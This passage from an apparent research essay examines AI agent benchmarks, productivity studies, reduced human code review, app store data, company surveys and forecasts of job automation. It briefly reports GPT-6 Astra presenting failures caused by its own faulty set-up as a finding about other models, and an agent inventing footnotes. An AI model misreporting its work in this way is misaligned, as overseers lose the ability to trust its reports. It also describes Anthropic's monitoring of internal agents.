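Agents score lower on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval, but project length probably explains little of the difference. The index's projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and Brand and Burnham give this as one reason for the lower scores. However, when the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long professionals had taken to complete them, agents passed the long ones at least as often as the short ones. The Center also decided against using the results to estimate time horizons, a measure based on the assumption that longer work is harder for AI.

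File types matter more. Over half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and most end in an ordinary office document, which a language model can produce and check as text. The Remote Labor Index mostly requires visual or audio files. The agents also worked with unfamiliar tools, because Photoshop and some other standard programs do not run on the Linux computers the researchers gave them.

The researchers' choice of projects made the difference larger. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This was a sensible way to build a hard benchmark, but it means that the 4 per cent score does not estimate how much of all freelance work AI could do. If half of an agency's projects were like those in GDPval and half like those in the index, AI would have matched the professionals on 39 per cent of them at the February scores.

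Both benchmarks give the agent everything it needs, so the available context can't explain the difference in scores. The grading rules are also similar, and both scores count ties as successes, but one difference may favour AI on GDPval. Its graders only decide which piece of work they prefer, so a polished memo could beat a worse one without being good enough to send. Graders on the Remote Labor Index also decide whether a client would accept the work, so they can fail an attractive delivery because a file is missing. Brand and Burnham note that we know little about how either group of graders made its comparisons, and that some graders may have relied on superficial qualities.

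### APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

APEX-Agents is closer to ordinary office conditions because the agent has to find what it needs among duplicates and other clients' files. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and some of the files concern other countries' laws.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best score rose from 30 per cent in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 75.5 per cent in late September (Claude Sonnet 5.5). Mercor has since released a new version of the tasks, so the two scores may not be comparable. Brand and Burnham also suspected that the original scaffold lowered models' scores by making them choose among 79 unfamiliar tools instead of writing code. Even so, an agent that passes three quarters of these tasks would be useful to a bank or a law firm.

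Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments at three levels of difficulty. In June 2026 the highest-scoring agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 24.0 per cent of them, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Most agents passed none of the assignments at the hardest level.

The same agent's average score was 42.8 per cent, because the average gives partial credit. An agent that completes nine of a tax return's ten sections correctly might score 90 per cent, but the client still can't file the return. OpenAI's more recent claim also uses partial credit. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on that measure in November, at about a twentieth of the estimated cost per task. The comparison is inexact because Fable 5.2's score left out nine of the 122 tasks.

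### Tasks that come with everything needed

Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI can automate a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. In all three, the agent gets one set of instructions and delivers one set of results. It cannot ask the client a question or show a draft, and it does not have to know the company's policies or plans.

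The benchmark leaves out much of the account manager's work on a quote. In the benchmark, someone has already decided that the company should make an offer and given the AI the right price list. At work, the account manager might remember that this client pays late, learn from a colleague that the factory is behind schedule, and persuade the client to order a different model. She is also the person the client will call if the machine arrives broken.

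The Remote Labor Index also excludes open-ended contracts, work in teams, and services such as tutoring that require contact with the client. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could pass every project and still do worse than people at the excluded work. Hong's later test on Epoch AI's own work supports this caution, because the six models that failed to meet the employee standard included the top two on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

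Brand and Burnham expect AI agents that score highly to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. Professionals would spend less time producing work themselves and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to do more in the long run. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having trained for the test, would probably have general skills much like a person's, so it could also learn new jobs as they appeared. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) that people and AI together would at first do better than either alone, but that AI alone would eventually be more efficient, as happened in chess. This argument is reasonable for an AI that can do nearly everything, but it gives little reason to expect the same of one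 that passes 16 per cent of a selected group of projects and is much better at some kinds of work than others.

### Passing 16 per cent of projects

An automation rate is also not a share of jobs or working hours. Suppose a design studio has five employees who each work 1,600 hours a year, or 8,000 hours in total. They spend 6,000 hours on 100 projects and the other 2,000 on meetings, quotes and complaints. The studio buys an agent that can complete 16 of the 100 projects to an acceptable standard.

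As with Manus, the agent succeeds mostly on small projects, so the 16 that pass would have taken the designers only 20 hours each, or 320 hours in total. But the designers don't know beforehand which projects will pass, so they try the agent on all 100 and spend an hour on each one writing instructions and checking the result. The net saving is 220 hours, or 44 for each designer, which is less than 3 per cent of their hours. The studio could take on three or four more projects a year, but it still needs all five people.

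Suppose the designers can use the agent's failed deliveries as drafts. The other 84 projects would have taken 5,680 hours, and starting from a draft saves a quarter of that, or 1,420 hours. Adding the 320 hours from the projects that passed and subtracting the 100 hours of instructions and checking gives a total saving of 1,640 hours. That is 20.5 per cent of all the studio's hours and slightly more than one designer works in a year. The automation rate is still 16 per cent, because a nearly finished animation and a corrupted file both count as failures.

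The studio would also have to pay for failed attempts. If Fable 5 used its full budget of $150 on every project and passed 15.8 per cent of them, each success would cost about $950 in model fees, more than the average project's price of $633. Most runs probably cost less, since the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that few would reach it. Checking might also take longer than an hour, because a client would not have a professional's version to compare with the agent's work.

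If the second studio has the same amount of work as before, it could manage with four designers, but if it lowers its prices and attracts a quarter more projects, it will need all five. Some evidence suggests that demand is changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

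## Statistics on apps, developers and companies that use agents

If agents are changing how much work gets done outside trials and benchmarks, large samples should show a change in how much code people write, how many products they release, how many people use those products, how much companies earn or how many people companies employ. So far, the effect on the amount of code is very large, and the effects on the other four are much smaller.

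### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public records with internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to see when developers started using AI tools. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the developer; and background agents, which take a task and work on it alone.

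Many developers use AI privately, so some apparent non-users in 2025 were really users. The researchers therefore matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how the two developers' activity changed.

People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check this, the researchers ran the same test on two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on activity, while activity showed a lasting rise of about 23 per cent after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Interactive agents raised commits by 109 per cent, so busy periods can explain only a small part of the effect.

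The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the program, and a release is a numbered version of the program for users.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
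| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Adding the effects of the tools together gives the study's best-known result, that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 180 per cent includes background agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, still far more than releases.

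Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose a stage receives x times as much material as before, while the human effort stays the same. With the values they estimated, the stage's own output is multiplied by

(0.75x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If x is infinitely large, the first term falls to zero and the stage's output rises by only 59 per cent. Five such stages separate lines of code from releases. Applying the formula at each one shows that a tool that wrote unlimited code, but helped with nothing else, would raise releases by less than 10 per cent.

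Interactive agents raised releases by 20 per cent, which this model implies they could only do by also helping with later stages. The researchers reach the same conclusion from the number of pull requests, which rose by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. They describe the model as highly stylised, and its two constants come from fitting a handful of numbers, so it is only a rough guide.

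### What happened to code review at one company

In most software companies, another person checks a pull request before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to this step when developers write much more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

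| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that received a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Developers opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as before. AI may not have caused all of this increase, and comparing developers with colleagues in the same months gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. The typical pull request also became longer, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

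Pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. If programmers send a reviewer 20 changes a day and the reviewer can read only ten, 200 changes will be waiting after 20 working days. The company can add reviewers, let the changes wait, read them less carefully or have an AI read them.

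At the company in the study, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The typical reviewer commented on as many pull requests as before but approved about twice as many without comment. Before the target, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the target, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a roughly ninefold increase in unreviewed changes.

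He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that undid an earlier change. This is reassuring about faults that people notice quickly, but less so about faults like Moltbook's open database, because developers undo a faulty change only after they know something is wrong with it.

Human review therefore limits output only while a company requires it. This company nearly doubled its output per developer partly by giving up some human review, a loss that its target didn't measure.

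*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. Anthropic has found that human code review now delays its work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

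### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share was 26 per cent in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026.

The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

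The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If much of the work was already close to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a small improvement could have moved a lot of it across.

Anthropic rated the work from its own internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measures and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic also sells Claude, and its staff probably know how to use it better than almost anyone. The measure covers only research and development, so it cannot show how much of the company's sales, legal or financial work Claude could lead.

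Agents can also work with little human supervision. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Each week, a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000, went to people. The employees who set the tasks presumably checked some of the results too.

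The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do only about 35 per cent more (1 / 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up much of the other work. But for each person to do the work of 100, the human time needed for the same work would have to fall to 1 per cent of what it was.

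### More new apps but no more use of them

Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four places where people get software. They counted an app when it first appeared in a store, so the counts exclude rejected submissions.

| Store | Before agents spread | Latest count | Use of new products in their first three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 | About 100,000 in April 2026 | Roughly flat |
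| Google Play | Down from over 120,000 in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025 | About 60,000 | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 a month in 2023 | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |

New product launches did not accelerate on the fourth, SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. The counts start around 2020, too late to compare the App Store's current rate with its 2016 peak. Google Play's latest figure is still half its mid-2020 level.

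The App Store's rise fits the timing of coding agents, since it began in 2025, when the first widely used ones came out, and sped up in 2026. Growth in the Chrome store began in 2024, before those agents, though browser extensions are simple enough that autocomplete may already have helped. Demand for AI products, rather than easier programming, may also explain some of the new apps.

The researchers measured use by downloads or, on the App Store, by the number of ratings. They added up the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. This total did not rise in any of the stores, so the average new app attracted fewer users. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where makers compete for a fixed number of hits.

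On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. In the Chrome store, the share of extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps reach nobody. They also rule out the possibility that people benefit by switching to apps that suit them better.

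That last conclusion seems too strong. If 40,000 apps came out each month and 21 per cent of them got ten ratings, 8,400 apps a month found at least a small audience. At 14 per cent, it would take 60,000 apps a month to reach the same number, and monthly releases on the App Store have since risen well above that. More apps than before may be finding a few users, even though a larger share fail. A flashcard app made for nurses and used by a few hundred of them would hardly affect the total for the whole store.

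The figures are strong evidence that agents had not produced a wave of popular new apps by early 2026. They don't show whether the new apps are worse or whether people have no time for more. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

### Earnings at large companies

McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveys companies every year about their use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,719 people surveyed in May and June. Among respondents from companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their company was scaling agents in at least one area of its work, meaning that it had moved beyond experiments and pilots. That was up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent.

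IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* found that 12 per cent of respondents, across companies of all sizes, reported scaling agents in IT, the most common area, and 3 per cent in manufacturing. These figures measure the scaling of agents in individual areas, which is much less than running a company with them.

Only 37 per cent of respondents said that AI had contributed anything to their company's earnings before interest and tax, but 80 per cent said it had made them personally more productive. IT Brief Australia reported 39 per cent for the earnings question in the 2025 survey, so that share hardly changed while the use of agents spread.

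The share of respondents who reported that AI contributed at least 5 per cent of earnings and brought significant value also stayed at about 6 per cent, so few companies can have moved from a small benefit to a large one. Flat shares could still hide smaller gains, because a company where AI's contribution grew from 1 to 4 per cent of earnings counts the same in both years.

The answers are estimates by people who may not know how much of their company's profit came from AI, which is hard to tell. Many respondents were also senior executives who may want their AI projects to look successful. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it benefits from a finding that most companies use AI widely but get little from it. This is a reason to be cautious about its explanation of the results, but the weak earnings figure is consistent with the Demirer study, which used records of what developers did.

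### Replacing suppliers and departments

Companies can have agents write software they would otherwise have bought. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their company had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build it with coding agents. The figure was 41 per cent at technology companies.

The question covers anything from a small add-on to an accounting system, so it doesn't show how much money suppliers lost. A company that builds its own software also has to maintain it and pay for the agents. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026. At that rate, a company with 500 developers would pay about $5.1 million a year, so part of what it saves by replacing a supplier's software would go to the supplier of the agents.

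Software companies' shares fell in early 2026 as investors worried that agents would replace the companies' products. The fall doesn't show that customers had already replaced much software, because share prices depend on what investors expect a company to earn over many years and can drop before any customer leaves. Suppose a software company will pay its owners $100 million next year, and investors want an annual return of 10 per cent. If they expect the payments to grow by 5 per cent a year indefinitely, the company is worth $2 billion (100 million / (0.10 − 0.05)). If they lower their growth forecast to 3 per cent, it is worth $1.43 billion, 29 per cent less.

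The best-known attempt to replace a department came earlier and used much weaker models. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant, which had automated much of the department's work, but began recruiting people for customer service again.

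### Employment

Companies have also cut fewer jobs than they expected to. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 per cent said it had, and two thirds reported little or no change. But the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39 per cent.

A company's output per developer can rise without it cutting developers. At the company in He and colleagues' study, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half. Some of the additional developers may have been managers who had gone back to writing code, but the company still used the gain to write more software rather than to employ fewer developers.

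### Why the later effects are small

One explanation for the weak later effects is that agents can't yet do the work beyond coding, such as deciding what to build, checking it and winning customers. Another is that agents could do more of this work, but companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. Better models would remove the first obstacle, perhaps quickly, but not the second.

History supports the second explanation. Demirer and colleagues compare their results with the decades after companies began buying computers, when productivity rose only once companies had also changed how people worked. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer blames workflows designed before AI and suggests smaller teams, with more people working on the final stages. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three quarters of the respondents who got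 the most from AI said their company had fundamentally redesigned its workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But the first group had only 92 respondents, and a company may redesign its workflows because it is already benefiting from AI.

The two studies of developers give conflicting evidence on why the effect of agents grew over time. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growing effect of interactive agents mainly to better models. In the other study, He and colleagues found that the gain grew as each developer used AI more and reached a doubling only after about nine months, which fits slow adjustment better. But they could not separate the effect of adjustment from that of improvements in the models. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

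Their comparison of old and new code is also ambiguous. AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and by about 12 per cent in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Agents may find old code harder to understand, or the teams that maintain it may have habits that are harder to change.

The app stores provide a better test, because a person who publishes an app alone has no departments to reorganise. If slow reorganisation were the main obstacle, these developers should already have attracted many more users. They released far more apps, but total use stayed flat. For new consumer apps, the main obstacle is therefore more likely to be users' limited attention, or agents' poor judgement of what people want, as in the AI Village's puzzle game.

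Large companies already have customers, so attention matters less to them and slow reorganisation is a more plausible explanation. Respondents expected job cuts that they did not make, which could be because reorganisation is slow or because managers overestimated what agents could do. The Demirer study ends in early 2026 and McKinsey's survey in June, so neither measures the effect of models released later.

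New companies built around agents from the start would help to show whether the obstacle is the agents or old workflows, since these companies have no old workflows to change. If they still hire people for the same later stages as other companies, the agents are probably the obstacle. Base44 was a new company of this kind, with AI at the centre of its product, and its founder had hired several people by the time he sold it.

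## Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a person's job

Forecasts of when AI will do people's work range from 2026 to 2050. Forecasters disagree about how fast agents are improving, and they also use similar words for very different achievements.

### What counts as doing the job

One test of whether AI has reached the "do your job" threshold, where it can take over a whole job, is whether an employer could leave the post empty for a year and give the work to an agent. The agent would get about as much supervision as the person had, and no colleague would do the work it missed. An agent replacing the bookkeeper at the building company would have to remember the supplier's promise and find last year's error, as well as process invoices.

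Jobs can disappear before AI can fully do them. Suppose agents can do 95 per cent of a bookkeeper's 40-hour week. She still has two hours of work that they can't do, so AI can't do her whole job. But a firm with 20 such bookkeepers has only 40 hours of human work left each week. If one person can do all of it, the firm could cut 19 posts. Jobs can also survive after AI can fully do them, because a law requires a person or customers prefer one.

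Forecasters also differ on how many kinds of work AI must be able to do. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) defines AGI as AI that can match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. It calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this standard, but notes that the definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, asks when AI will be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that reached that level in 95 of 100 such occupations would easily meet a requirement of "most" but not one of "every", and the last five might take the longest.

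### The published dates

The table includes Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | When they said it | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | A billion-dollar company with one employee | 2026, with 70 to 80% confidence |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | A research "intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction | September 2026; OpenAI says it met this goal |
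| AI Futures Project | April 2025 | A "superhuman coder" that does an AI company's coding much faster than its best engineer | March 2027 in the scenario |
| OpenAI | Restated September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests that includes an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, which passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
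| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates and now forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. That is close to the "do your job" threshold, but AI is unusually good at coding. The Metaculus questions are further from that threshold, because an AI could do every office job and still fail to assemble a model car, or pass all the tests for weakly general AI and still be unable to hold a job.

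The institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Combining the two answers gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their median without that assumption would be later.

OpenAI's intern shows how a forecast can come true without AI being able to do the job. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's definition of the intern includes work that would take a skilled researcher several days. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows this because the intern works under direction. OpenAI's 2028 date is also the company's own target, so it has reasons to announce an ambitious one.

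### Amodei's one-person company

As of December 2026, no well-known company clearly fulfils Amodei's forecast. Medvi's $1.8 billion was expected revenue, not a valuation, and Base44 had several employees and sold for far less than a billion dollars. A private company could fulfil the forecast without outsiders knowing what it is worth.

A miss would count against Amodei but would not show that his reasoning was wrong, because his 75 per cent confidence allowed a one in four chance of it. A sceptic who gave the forecast a 5 per cent chance would have put the chance of a miss at 95 per cent, so a miss would favour the sceptic's estimate over Amodei's by nearly four to one.

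The forecast of a billion-dollar company with one employee is also a poor test of when AI will be able to do a person's job. A founder could build such a company by buying services from other companies, or with a simple product that spreads as Wordle did. AI could also become able to do many people's jobs without anyone founding such a company, since most employers already have staff and customers.

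### Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own work

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested the question more directly in February 2026 by giving agents parts of his own job, and he describes the results in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Like Kapoor and colleagues, Ho thinks benchmarks are limited to tasks that are easy to mark, so he wants people to try agents on their own work. He chose three tasks he expected to be difficult for agents and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get them to do each one.

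The first was to rebuild the web interface for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has more than 40 parameters. Claude Code had the academic paper, the original web page and descriptions of the charts. It quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were very different from the real model's. The site also lacked some features, including one for comparing two sets of assumptions.

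Ho then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already published, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He gave it the data and examples of Epoch AI's style. The first draft had no graphs or links and omitted some of the survey questions. Ho gave about 40 comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he concluded that it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

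The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch AI's website, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

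Ho forecast when an agent would do each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | When he expected even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE interface | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish an article on two sites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho forecast the latest date for the article, even though he finds writing it much easier than building the interface. Writing quality is hard to measure, which makes it hard to train a model to write better. AI companies also have more to gain from coding. Ho estimates that the United States has 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $226 billion a year for software engineers and $25 billion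 for writers.

### How Ho's odds have held up

Epoch AI expanded Ho's experiment in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

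In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The researchers still count this score as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The agents may also have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job.

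Some of the mistakes involved judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models, though its own set-up had caused it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a chart with too much information.

Unlike Ho's test, the expanded test left out publishing and gave its agents no comments on their drafts. The closest matches to his other two tasks were the interactive tools and short research reports, and no model could reliably meet the standard. Hong later tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and reached the same conclusion.

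These results fit Ho's odds, but they are weak evidence that he is a good forecaster. If the three tasks were independent, his odds implied a 77 per cent chance that agents would fail all three by the end of 2026 (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). The results are stronger evidence against anyone who expected rapid success. A forecaster who gave each task even odds would have put the chance of three failures at only 12.5 per cent.

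There is less evidence about the publishing task, although agents have become better at using a computer screen. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. The game requires many correct clicks over a long period, as publishing an article does. But Ho would also need to trust an agent with access to the publish button.

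### What a time horizon measures

Ho used the time horizon as a guide for the GATE task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Ziegler, Barnes and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then had AI models attempt the same ones. They fitted a curve to the results to show how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

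A horizon of 16 hours means that an agent succeeds at half of the test tasks that take a person 16 hours. The agent's own working time can be very different. It might finish one of these tasks in an hour, or run all night and fail at a task that takes a person two hours. The test tasks are mainly software tasks with clear instructions, so the horizon doesn't show that the agent can do half of all 16-hour tasks.

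In the first study, OpenAI's o3 had the longest horizon, at around 110 minutes. In February 2026, Ho put GPT-5.2's horizon at 6.6 hours and expected the longest to reach about a day by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, had already reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

METR cautions that time-horizon measurements near 16 hours are noisy, and it considers anything higher unreliable with its current tasks. The curve is reliable only where the test has many tasks that models sometimes fail. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, researchers can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing three experts on each of 20 month-long tasks would take 60 months of their work, or about $1 million at $100 an hour.

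A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for an employee. Suppose an agent has the same risk of making a mistake that causes the task to fail in every hour's worth of work. If it finishes 16-hour tasks half the time, it will finish 99 per cent of tasks only when they are no longer than about 14 minutes. METR's 80 per cent horizon, about 3 hours, is closer to what an employer needs, though many employers would still find one failure in five unacceptable.

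### From 16 hours to a month

To extrapolate, divide the target length by the current horizon and count how many times the horizon would have to double. A working month is about 167 hours, so

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

The horizon doubled about every seven months over the six years to early 2026, according to The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts it at 4 to 4.5 months. 3.4 doublings would take about 14 months at the four-month rate and about 24 months at the seven-month rate.

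The table repeats this for other starting points, counting from April 2026. Ho reports that horizons for visual computer use, in which an agent looks at a screen and clicks, are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but growing at about the same rate.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
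| 3 hours, at 80% success | 5.8 | 23 months (early 2028) | 41 months (late 2029) |
| 24 minutes, computer use, 40 times shorter | 8.7 | 35 months (early 2029) | 61 months (spring 2031) |
| 10 minutes, computer use, 100 times shorter | 10.0 | 40 months (mid-2029) | 70 months (early 2032) |

The same trend can therefore imply that AI will be able to do month-long tasks in 2027 or in 2032, depending on the kind of work, the reliability required and the doubling time. The dates in the computer-use rows may be too late, because Ho's ratio dates from February and agents have improved since. If the gap had narrowed from 40 times to 10 times, for example, the dates would be two doublings earlier, or 8 to 14 months.

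Raising the target from a month-long task to a year-long one adds only 14 to 25 months to the forecast, because a working year is 12 times as long as a working month, or 3.6 doublings. But completing a year-long task differs from holding a job for a year, because someone defines the task at the start and nobody changes it halfway through.

### Whether the trends will last

The best argument for early dates is that simple extrapolation has worked well so far. Between February and April, the horizon grew more than half as much as Ho expected it to grow in the whole year, if the noisy measurement is right. Broader measures have not slowed either. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a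 year since late 2024. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 per cent, according to Hindustan Times.

One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* goes further, saying that several measures are improving faster than exponentially. Its author also had Claude Fable work alone for nine hours on software projects that he thought would have taken a team well over a week. The projects and estimates were his own, but they fit the MirrorCode results.

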